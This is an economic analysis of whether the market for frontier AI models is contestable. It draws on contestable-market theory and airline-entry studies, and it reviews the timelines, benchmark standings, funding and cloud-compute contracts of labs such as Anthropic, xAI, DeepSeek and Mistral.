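# New frontier AI labs as evidence on whether AI markets are contestable

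## What the theory of contestable markets says, and what entry can prove

A market is contestable if the threat of new entry keeps existing firms from charging much more than their costs. The idea dates from the early 1980s and matters most for industries with few firms, because it implies that prices need not be high even when there are only a few sellers, or just one. The companies that build the largest AI models form such an industry. They compete at the frontier, the level of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. Reaching it takes a great deal of compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Much of that capacity belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

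Several companies founded since 2021 have nonetheless matched the leaders or come close, including Anthropic and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Scholars disagree about whether this supports the contestability thesis, the claim that the market for frontier models is contestable enough for the threat of entry to discipline its leaders. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that high training costs do not keep competitors out, because fast followers can, for a fraction of the cost, train models as good as the frontier was six months earlier. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a concentrated market because established firms control complementary assets, the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that entrants need and incumbents can ration.

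### Hit-and-run entry

Baumol (1982) presented the theory in *Contestable Markets*, his address as departing president of the American Economic Association. The address summarised a book he published that year with John Panzar and Robert Willig. In a perfectly contestable market, as they define it, entrants have the same technology and costs as incumbents, and customers think as well of their products. Entrants have no sunk costs, meaning that a firm that leaves can recover whatever it spent on entering through resale or reuse. An entrant can also set up, sell and leave before incumbents change their prices, so it can use the prices it sees beforehand to judge whether to enter.

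Suppose a monopolist in such a market earns more than a normal return on its capital. A newcomer can copy its output at the same cost, charge slightly less, take its customers and still make money. If the monopolist then cuts its price, the newcomer sells its equipment and leaves with its gains. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. The monopolist can prevent it only by producing without waste and accepting a normal return. In equilibrium it does both, without any firm having to enter.

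With two or more sellers, the theory has the stronger implication that price must equal marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. This fits AI badly because answering one more query costs very little compared with training the model, so a price equal to marginal cost would never pay for the training. Baumol acknowledged that marginal-cost prices bankrupt firms whose average costs keep falling with scale. For AI models, then, a price "near costs" has to mean near average cost, including the cost of training.

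The theory also distinguishes whether a market is a natural monopoly from whether it is contestable, two questions that the debate about AI tends to conflate. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several can. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is one, but that doesn't settle whether AI is contestable. A natural monopoly with no sunk costs would still be contestable, and a market with room for five firms might not be if entrants couldn't recover their investment when they left.

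### An invented example

How far a real market falls short of perfect contestability depends on how much money an entrant can't recover if it leaves, and how long it has before prices drop. In an invented example, a new lab spends $2 billion to enter. If it gave up, it could sell its chips for $1.2 billion, but the $0.8 billion it spent on salaries, data and electricity is sunk. (A lab that leases its compute on short terms would sink less.) At current prices, the lab would earn $0.4 billion a year. For simplicity, the example has no interest, and the lab earns nothing more once incumbents respond.

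If incumbents respond after one year, the lab has earned $0.4 billion against $0.8 billion in sunk costs, which leaves its owners $0.4 billion worse off than if they had stayed out. Investors who foresee this will not fund entry, so the high prices persist. If incumbents take three years to respond, the lab earns $1.2 billion and comes out $0.4 billion ahead. It breaks even if they respond after two years (the $0.8 billion sunk cost divided by $0.4 billion in yearly earnings).

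The same arithmetic shows how high incumbents can set prices without attracting entry. If they can respond within a year, they can set prices at which an entrant would earn up to $0.8 billion a year, double the figure above. If they need three years, the limit falls to about $0.27 billion a year. With no sunk cost, the limit is zero however short the delay, which is Baumol's result.

A model that soon goes out of date shortens the window even if incumbents never change their prices. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theory of the industry in which buyers care how a model compares with its rivals, so each rival's advance reduces the value of the models already on sale, which the paper calls the Red Queen effect. If better models made the invented lab's product unsaleable after eighteen months, the lab would have earned $0.6 billion and lost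 $0.2 billion. To stay in business, it would have to train another model, sinking more money.

Rapid ageing also helps entrants, because an incumbent's last training run stops protecting it just as quickly. Imitation may lower the sunk cost as well. A follower that sank only $0.15 billion would profit even from a six-month window, which would bring in $0.2 billion if the follower could earn at the same rate with a model half a year behind the best. Much of the disagreement over fast followers is about whether they could.

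### Sunk costs large and small

Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, argued that even a tiny sunk cost can remove the threat of entry, whereas the preceding example suggests that the effect of sunk costs is a matter of degree. In his model, two firms make an identical product at the same constant unit cost. One is already in the market, and the other must sink a small sum, ε, to enter. If it enters, the two undercut each other until price equals unit cost, and the entrant loses ε. It therefore stays out, and the incumbent charges the monopoly price. This holds for any ε above zero, as long as monopoly profit exceeds it. On Baumol's view, a slight sunk cost should let price exceed cost only slightly, but in Stiglitz's model it leads to the full monopoly price because the prospect of fierce competition deters entry.

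Stiglitz thought the theory of contestable markets was especially unsuited to innovative industries, where most research spending is sunk. He thought the problem also applied to short-lived investments, a point relevant to AI models with a commercial life of months.

Stiglitz's result depends on an immediate price war between identical products. If the price war is delayed, as in the invented case, a small sunk cost doesn't deter an entrant that has time to earn it back. Weaker price competition after entry also encourages firms to enter. Stiglitz's own paper shows that if a law set a minimum price just high enough for two firms sharing the market to recover ε each, both would enter. AI models are not identical, so a newcomer can hope to keep some customers at a profit. Stefanadis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, offered a different reply, in which the crucial test is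 the cost of contracting with customers. An entrant that can sign up buyers before it spends anything knows its revenue in advance. This would be awkward for an AI lab, because customers would have to commit to a model that nobody had yet tried. Stefanadis also remarked that incumbent monopolists like to use the contestability argument in antitrust cases, so it should be treated with some caution when a leading lab makes it.

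John Sutton's objection is about the size of the sunk cost, which the invented example took as given. In some industries technology fixes that cost, and a bigger market has room for more plants. In others, as Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), firms choose to spend more on research or advertising to beat their rivals on quality. A larger market raises the reward for winning, so this spending, which economists call an endogenous sunk cost, grows with it. If the invented lab's market doubled, it might earn $0.8 billion a year, but if the research needed to compete also doubled, the lab would have to sink $1.6 billion and would still take two years to break even, so growth would not have made entry easier. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) compared industries of both kinds and supported most of Sutton's predictions. It found that market growth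 reduced the minimum level of concentration faster where technology fixed the sunk cost.

Goldstein and Salib's account of fast following is in effect a reply to Sutton. If the leaders' discoveries make it cheap to reach the previous frontier, a newcomer need not match their spending. That works only if enough customers will accept models behind the current frontier. Sutton's argument is about how many firms survive, and a market with three surviving firms can still have low prices.

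### Tests on airline routes

Economists tested the theory on US airlines, which its proponents had held up as a prime example because an aircraft can be moved from an unprofitable route to a better one. *Concentration, Potential Entry, and Performance in the Airline Industry* (Hurdle, Johnson, Joskow and colleagues, 1989) studied 867 nonstop city pairs and found that market structure mattered for fares, which it should not in a perfectly contestable market. But comparisons between routes can mislead, because a route that is cheap to serve may have both more carriers and lower fares without one causing the other.

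Whinston and Collins (1990), in *Entry, Contestability, and Deregulated Airline Markets*, avoided this by looking at share prices. Incumbents in a contestable market earn no excess profit, so they have none to lose when a rival enters. But when the low-fare carrier People Express announced 24 new routes in 1984 and 1985, the average incumbent on each lost roughly $3 million to $6 million in market value, and incumbents' fares later fell by about 35%. People Express may have had lower costs than its rivals, but the losses still imply that incumbents either had been earning excess profits or had sunk costs that kept them in the market, and perfect contestability allows neither. The sample is narrow, since all but two of the routes involved Newark.

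Neither study separates the effect of threatened entry from the effect of actual entry. Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, separated the two by studying the expansion of Southwest Airlines. Southwest often began operating at an airport without immediately flying from there to every other airport in its network. Once it served both ends of a route, the chance that it would start flying that route rose to 18.5% per quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one end. Goolsbee and Syverson tracked the major carriers' fares on 704 routes that came under this threat between 1993 and 2004, comparing them with fares on the same routes two to three years earlier.

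Incumbents' fares were down 17% by the quarter in which Southwest opened at the second airport, and the fall eventually exceeded 29% after Southwest began flying the route. The drop at the threat stage was still 15% when the two economists allowed for what the same carriers charged on other routes from the same airports, so lower airport costs do not explain it. Kwoka and Shumilkina (2010), in *The Price Effect of Eliminating Potential Competition*, found that the merger of USAir and Piedmont raised fares by 5% to 6% on routes that one airline served and the other might have entered. That was more than half the increase on routes where the two had competed directly.

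The airline evidence therefore falls between Baumol and Stiglitz. Potential competition lowered fares, though by less than actual competition did. If the routes had been perfectly contestable, fares would already have been at cost, and a threat from an equally efficient rival would not have changed them. If small sunk costs had made the threat empty, fares would not have fallen until Southwest flew. The threat came from one identifiable carrier with staff and gates at both ends of the route, and incumbents did not cut fares to neighbouring airports. The nearest equivalent in AI is a funded lab with compute and a research team, which is much more than the possibility that somebody might start one.

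### What observed entry can show

A market can be contestable even if no new firms enter it. Baumol pointed out that where firms can enter and leave at little cost, high concentration and a long absence of new entrants "may be signs of virtue, not of vice", since incumbents may be deterring rivals by keeping prices low.

Entry is also not sufficient to show that a market is contestable. Firms enter where they expect to make money, so a wave of entry may mean that the threat of entry had not been holding prices down. It may also mean only that demand has grown or costs have changed, which draws entrants into contestable markets too. An entrant can match the incumbents' prices instead of undercutting them, or it can displace an incumbent and leave the market as concentrated as before. A backer may also fund entry that loses money. In the invented case, a backer that expected to make more than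 $0.4 billion by selling the lab chips or cloud services could sensibly cover the loss after a one-year price response. That entry would not show whether a lab without such a backer would follow.

Part of the disagreement is about what "contestable" means. In the strict sense, a market is contestable if the threat of entry keeps prices near costs. Competition for the market is rivalry to become the leading supplier, and it can be intense without keeping prices near costs. Stiglitz observed that a race to be first can use up the profits from being first and still leave prices above marginal cost and resources badly used. Policy documents often use "contestable" to mean only that a market is open to newcomers. In June 2026 the OECD hoped for AI markets that stay "open, innovative and contestable", and Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, urged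 antitrust authorities to protect contestability in a market they expected to tend towards natural monopoly. The OECD also reported that technological leadership among AI models had been "repeatedly contested", which is evidence of competition for the market.

| Claim | Observations that would support it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict contestability | Prices stay near average cost, training included, even while one lab is clearly ahead. Incumbents cut prices when a credible rival raises money, before it has a product. | Margins over average cost stay high for years and nobody enters. Prices move only once a rival's model is on sale. |
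| Competition for the market | The lead changes hands often, and research spending absorbs the leaders' profits. | One lab stays ahead for years and pays for each new lead out of the last. |
| Openness to newcomers | New labs reach the frontier with money from investors who have no other stake in the industry. | Only labs with a hyperscaler or another incumbent behind them get there, and each cohort needs more money and time. |

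Falling prices alone do little to distinguish these claims, because the cost of running a model of a given quality is also falling, and even a monopolist usually passes on part of a cost reduction. Testing strict contestability requires knowing the gap between price and average cost, but outsiders can usually see only the price.

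## Case histories: which new labs reached the frontier, and how long it took

Time to frontier is the number of months from a lab's founding to its first model that matched the best public models on a named measure. Outsiders can usually date that release, though they can rarely see the lab's costs. The time depends on the measure. xAI's Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, in February 2025, 23 months after the company's founding. xAI first led the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with Grok 4 in July 2025, after 28 months. That was on an earlier version of the index, which was last revised in October and now combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

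Revisions to the index also change models' scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 points in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis gave it 47 on version 4.3 of the index. Artificial Analysis put the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) at 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5, but the 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind. Tests with private questions or answers, which labs can't easily train for, make up 60% of version 5. The wider gap may therefore mean that weaker labs had tuned their models to the public tests, although harder tests would also widen the gap by themselves. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities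 Index* is better suited to long comparisons because it puts models on a single scale over time.

In the table, index scores are comparable only within the same version.

| Lab | Founded | Founders' previous employers | First model at or near the frontier | Months taken | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (Chatbot Arena) | About 37 | Claude Opus 5.5 first in October, with 58 on version 5 |
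| Mistral | April 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Mistral Large, February 2024 (near it, on a knowledge test) | 10 | Large 4: 38 on version 4.3, where the leaders had 53 |
| xAI | March 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft | Grok 3, February 2025 (Chatbot Arena) | 23 | Grok 4.6: 61 in August, 31 on a later version |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | R1, January 2025 (mathematics tests) | 18 | V4.1 Flash: 32 on version 5 |
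| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI, Apple | None | 30 so far | No release |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mostly OpenAI | None | 22 so far | Inkling 2 Small: 31 in November |

### Anthropic and Mistral

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Anthropic says it finished training a first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for safety testing, so measuring its progress by public release dates may make it look slower than it was. It released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. A year later, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena.

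Anthropic is now one of the firms that newcomers have to catch. In late October 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index, and the two companies had all of the top five models. By mid-November a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was first. That a firm with no product in 2022 overtook the leader of the day is good evidence of competition for the market. It is weaker evidence of strict contestability, because Anthropic's rise changed which labs led more than it changed their number. Artificial Analysis noted in July that one or two labs had held the top of the index for most of the time since late 2022.

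Mistral got close to the frontier much faster. Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded it in Paris in April 2023. Ten months later Mistral Large scored 81.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Mistral called it the second-best model generally available through an API. That ranking was out of date a week later, when Anthropic released Claude 3.

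Mistral has not kept pace. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that when the company launched Large 4 in October 2026, it described the model as pushing it back toward the open-weight frontier. Mistral thereby conceded that it had fallen behind. It also claimed that the model was competitive with the strongest open models anywhere. But Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 scored 38 on an independent index, the best result from outside the United States and China, though it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

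According to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026), Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. Such customers may stay even when better models exist, which gives Mistral a business but puts little pressure on prices at the frontier. Mistral is also not well placed to undercut the leaders, since LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) identified running costs as Large 4's biggest weakness.

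### xAI and DeepSeek

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023 with researchers from several leading labs. The company says it took 122 days in 2024 to get the first 100,000 Nvidia chips running at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. It trained Grok 3 there, and the model led Chatbot Arena a few months later.

It then fell behind. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, scored 54 on the index, 16 points above its predecessor, Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). That implies a score of 38 for Grok 4.3, when the best model had 60. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from the same month, says the company had rented spare computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet because its own models were no longer competitive. If a lab can rent out its chips, what it spent on them is not entirely a sunk cost.

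By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed it in February 2026 and runs it as a unit called SpaceXAI. Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that the unit introduced Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX was about to acquire. In August Grok 4.6 scored 61, two points below Claude Opus 5, and Artificial Analysis declared SpaceXAI back at the frontier. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described this as two tech giants, SpaceX and Meta, gaining on a newer generation of startups. On that reading, the comeback shows what a rich parent company can do and has little to do with new entry.

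Later evidence also makes the comeback look weaker. Artificial Analysis now gives Grok 4.6 a score of 31, apparently on version 5 of its index, where the leaders score in the high fifties. The International Business Times UK reported that Musk said in November that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

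Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had stocked up on Nvidia chips before the United States restricted exports of the best ones to China in October 2022. Counting from the founding date therefore leaves out some of DeepSeek's preparation. In December 2024 it released V3, which was comparable in DeepSeek's own tests to the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The United States barred exports of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

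R1 followed in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length before answering, as o1 did. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. This is the most favourable of the six histories for the contestability thesis, because DeepSeek had neither a hyperscaler's backing nor unrestricted access to the best chips.

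But DeepSeek caught up with the leaders without passing them, and it has since fallen behind. In August its V4 Flash scored about 50 on the index, while the leaders scored just over 60, according to a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. He noted that V4 Flash cost a small fraction as much per task. In late October a newer version, V4.1 Flash, was 26 points behind the leader on version 5 of the index. Liang has said that the lab's main problem is the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. If so, trade policy is part of what holds DeepSeek back, and it would not restrict an entrant elsewhere.

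### Two tests still running

Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. They pledged to avoid distraction by "product cycles" (Hetzner, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, 2024). In July 2026 the lab got access to Nvidia's next generation of hardware (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). A month later, Globes reported a claim by Gavin Baker, one of the lab's investors, that a first model was days away (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

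In October, FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reported that the lab had gone 28 months without releasing a model, product or paper. It estimated an 8% chance of any public release or announcement before 2027, down from 38% in August. By early December, the lab had released and announced nothing. FutureSearch expects it to reach the frontier around April 2031 without showing the public anything before then.

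The lab chose this silence, so outsiders can infer little from it about whether the research is going well. But an unreleased model takes no customers from the leaders, so it can hold down their prices only if they expect it to go on sale soon.

Thinking Machines Lab has been more open. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025, and it released its first model, Inkling, 17 months later. The company trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, the fragments of text, image and sound that a model processes. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) calls the model "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and offers it as a base for customers to adapt. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, emphasized the company's modesty about the model. The company released Inkling 2 Small, which had an index score of 31, on 5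 November (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Later that month it released Inkling 2 Mini, a still smaller model for laptops (Constantin, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, 2026).

Inkling 2 Small is close to the frontier on some tasks and far behind on others. In the company's own test on 69 problems in speeding up code for AI chips, it solved 54 on average and GPT-6 Astra solved 63. On FrontierCode 2.0, which counts a coding task as done if a project's maintainer would accept the change, it scored 25%, against 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. On scientific research tasks it scored about 6%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The model is therefore a real alternative to the leaders for customers who want faster chip code, but not for research laboratories.

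### Labs that dropped out

Any list of prominent labs overrepresents survivors. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI also raised large sums to build their own models, and all three lost their leaders to bigger companies during a five-month period in 2024.

Inflection may have been the closest to the frontier. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both formerly of DeepMind, founded it in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman. On 7 March 2024 it announced a model that it said averaged more than 94% of GPT-4's performance. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and most of the staff went with them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the deal as a merger, found Inflection a weak competitor, and cleared it. So a lab could come near the frontier on benchmarks within two years and still matter little in the market.

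In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan, the head of Adept and a former OpenAI executive, and some of his team. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have required it to focus heavily on fundraising. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had come from Google, returned there in August 2024. Most of their employees stayed, but the company said it would rely more on other firms' models.

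These exits complicate the theory because they encourage entry but also remove possible rivals. They encourage entry by reducing what a new lab's investors stand to lose. Microsoft paid Inflection for a licence, and press reports said that investors would get their money back. *The Warring States Period* likewise explains some investment in newer labs by the investors' right to be repaid first if an incumbent buys the company. But the loss of possible rivals was enough to raise fares when USAir merged with Piedmont.

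The list of six also omits at least one success. Moonshot, a Beijing company founded in March 2023, reached third place on the index 40 months later, in July 2026, when its Kimi K3 scored three points below the leader.

### Where the knowledge came from

Five of the six labs have founders who came from established AI developers. California, where most of the American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining or starting a competitor, so an incumbent there can't easily stop its researchers from leaving to compete with it. But incumbents can hire founders away from the new labs. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company, and two co-founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Because the pool of credible entrants is small and incumbents know most of the people in it,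 they can more easily anticipate entry, as airlines could when Southwest opened at a second airport, and more easily prevent it by hiring the founders or buying their companies.

DeepSeek is the exception, since Liang recruited largely from recent graduates of Chinese universities. How they caught up so quickly is disputed. It was surely partly because leading labs had published many of their methods. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may also have helped. DeepSeek has shown that distillation works well by training much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. These models gained a good deal of R1's reasoning ability.

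In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid, but gave no details. DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when its paper on R1 appeared in *Nature*. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train the underlying V3 contained text generated by those models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain, but he thought other labs' success in reproducing the method suggested that DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's outputs.

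Anthropic added to the accusations in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. Even if the charge is right, it can't explain R1, because it concerns a later period.

The dispute affects how much we can conclude from DeepSeek's history. Goldstein and Salib's argument about fast followers depends on imitation being cheap, and distillation makes it cheaper. But a lab that relies on distillation needs access to its rivals' models, which the rivals can try to cut off. *The Warring States Period* reports that Anthropic's coding tool secretly transmitted users' time zones to try to prevent distillation by Chinese labs. A lab that relies on distillation would also struggle to surpass the models it learns from.

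### Labs founded after 2023

By early December 2026, no lab founded after 2023 had reached the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. The field was most open in July, when six labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta) had a model above 50, up from two in early June. The youngest of them, Moonshot and xAI, were both founded in March 2023. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked the same six at the top, with Google seventh. *The Warring States Period* concludes that the frontier has reopened although barriers to entry have not fallen, because the American challengers that returned to it have other businesses to pay for repeated attempts.

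Lack of time may be part of the explanation. Safe Superintelligence has already had well over the 18 months that DeepSeek took and the 23 that xAI took on Chatbot Arena, and Thinking Machines has had more than 18. But neither has had the 37 months that Anthropic took, which Safe Superintelligence will reach in July 2027 and Thinking Machines in March 2028. The labs' aims also complicate the comparison, because Safe Superintelligence has ruled out ordinary product releases and Thinking Machines sells models for customers to adapt. A better test would be a lab founded since 2024 that tries to sell the best general model and has the money to keep trying.

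## Funding and contracts: what entry cost and who paid

Five of the six labs have taken money from a company that sells them chips or computing capacity. These companies are strategic investors, meaning investors that also supply the lab, sell its models or compete with it. Strategic investors can afford to fund entry that loses money. The table covers only completed funding rounds and excludes agreements to buy compute.

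| Lab | Completed rounds | Largest known investors | Main compute suppliers | Suppliers that invest or compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $141bn up to October 2026, then $117.6bn in November | Amazon, Google | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX | Google, Amazon and Microsoft do both; SpaceX competes |
| Mistral | About €2.8bn by September 2025, some of it debt | ASML, which builds chip-making machines | Nvidia, Microsoft | Microsoft does both; Nvidia invests |
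| xAI | Over $30bn of equity by January 2026 | Private funds, Tesla, SpaceX | Its own data centres, with Nvidia chips | Nvidia invests |
| DeepSeek | About $7.4bn in June 2026; High-Flyer paid before that | Liang Wenfeng | Its own data centres, with Nvidia chips | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3bn by April 2025, plus an undisclosed sum in July 2026 | Venture funds, Alphabet, Nvidia | Google, Nvidia | Google does both; Nvidia invests |
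| Thinking Machines Lab | About $2bn in July 2025, plus an undisclosed sum in March 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia invests |

The $141 billion figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the registration statement that Anthropic filed before its public offering. Anthropic then received $91.6 billion from the offering in November and sold another $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier backers also included venture firms such as Spark, Menlo and Sequoia, according to Fortune (2026), so suppliers never provided all of its money.

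xAI's total stops at its absorption by SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its own public offering that June, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) notes, but it also has rockets and satellites to pay for.

### How a supplier's investment works

In November 2025 Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which is twice the most the two companies had pledged to invest. In a deal of this kind, the investors pay cash for shares, which they keep, and the lab returns much of the cash to the cloud investor over several years by paying for its services. The cloud company uses part of that revenue to buy chips, so some of the money also reaches Nvidia.

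Such an investment can cost a supplier much less than the stated amount. Suppose a chipmaker invests $2.5 billion in a lab that spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. At a gross margin of 70%, roughly what Nvidia has earned in recent years, the chipmaker earns $1.75 billion above its production costs, so its shares in the lab have a net cost of $0.75 billion. This holds only if the chipmaker would not otherwise have made the sale. When chips are scarce and another customer would have bought them, selling to the lab adds no profit, and the shares cost the full $2.5 billion.

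*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes the terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity, consultation rights, a degree of exclusivity and, in some cases, a share of revenue. Some also gained access to technical and financial information that the labs did not share with others. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff worried that these terms could make it costly for labs to switch clouds and harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

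The investor may also sell the lab's models to its own cloud customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Through these marketplaces, a young lab can reach customers without the large sales force it would otherwise need, and the cloud company gains some control over which labs reach them.

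In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether three partnerships amounted to mergers. The lowest level of control that counts as a merger in British law is material influence. The authority decided that Microsoft did not have that much influence over Mistral, and later reached the same conclusion about Google's influence over Anthropic. It dropped the case of Amazon and Anthropic only because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined share of supply were both too small. These decisions were about jurisdiction, and the authority never ruled on whether the partnerships harmed competition.

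A stake can also affect prices without giving its owner any influence over the company. Google's agreement with Anthropic limits Google's ownership to 14.99%. At that limit, Google would lose about 15 cents as a shareholder for every dollar of profit it took from Anthropic by charging less. That slightly weakens Google's incentive to compete, but not Anthropic's.

### What Anthropic owes and what it has spent

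Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to its amended IPO filing (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver. The Google and Microsoft contracts run until 2033 and Amazon's until 2036. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Much of this spending therefore becomes a sunk cost when Anthropic signs, years before it pays.

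Anthropic's suppliers also lend to it. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt. Amazon promised up to $15 billion in further financing. It releases the money in steps of $5 billion when Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity, so the funding arrives as Anthropic takes on more of Amazon's product.

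In exchange, the suppliers got a large financial interest and few votes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the supplier-investors hold non-voting shares and that Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon, and about 13 times the $18 billion Amazon lists as its investment. Anyone who had bought the same securities would have made a large profit without selling Anthropic any compute. In hindsight, Anthropic's entry did not need a backer with a second source of profit, although investors in 2023 could not have known that.

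According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing, out of the $141 billion it had raised. Leaving aside its future spending commitments, investors had therefore covered a net outflow of only about $10 billion in five and a half years, and customers had paid for the rest. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of revenue a year later. Ten billion dollars is still a large sum, and because Anthropic succeeded, it may understate what entry would cost other labs. A new entrant would also have to catch up with a leader that now spends far more than Anthropic's rivals did in 2023.

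At the offering price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. About $249 billion of that was cash, including the proceeds of the offering, which leaves some $1.25 trillion for a business that had used up about $10 billion of outside money. In a perfectly contestable market, a firm would be worth about the cost of building another one. Whinston and Collins applied the same logic to airline shares. Investors evidently expect Anthropic to earn large profits that newcomers will not compete away. They may be wrong, and some of the value is a reward for taking a risk that ruined other labs, but a gap this size is hard to explain unless investors expect prices well above average cost.

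### The apparent exceptions

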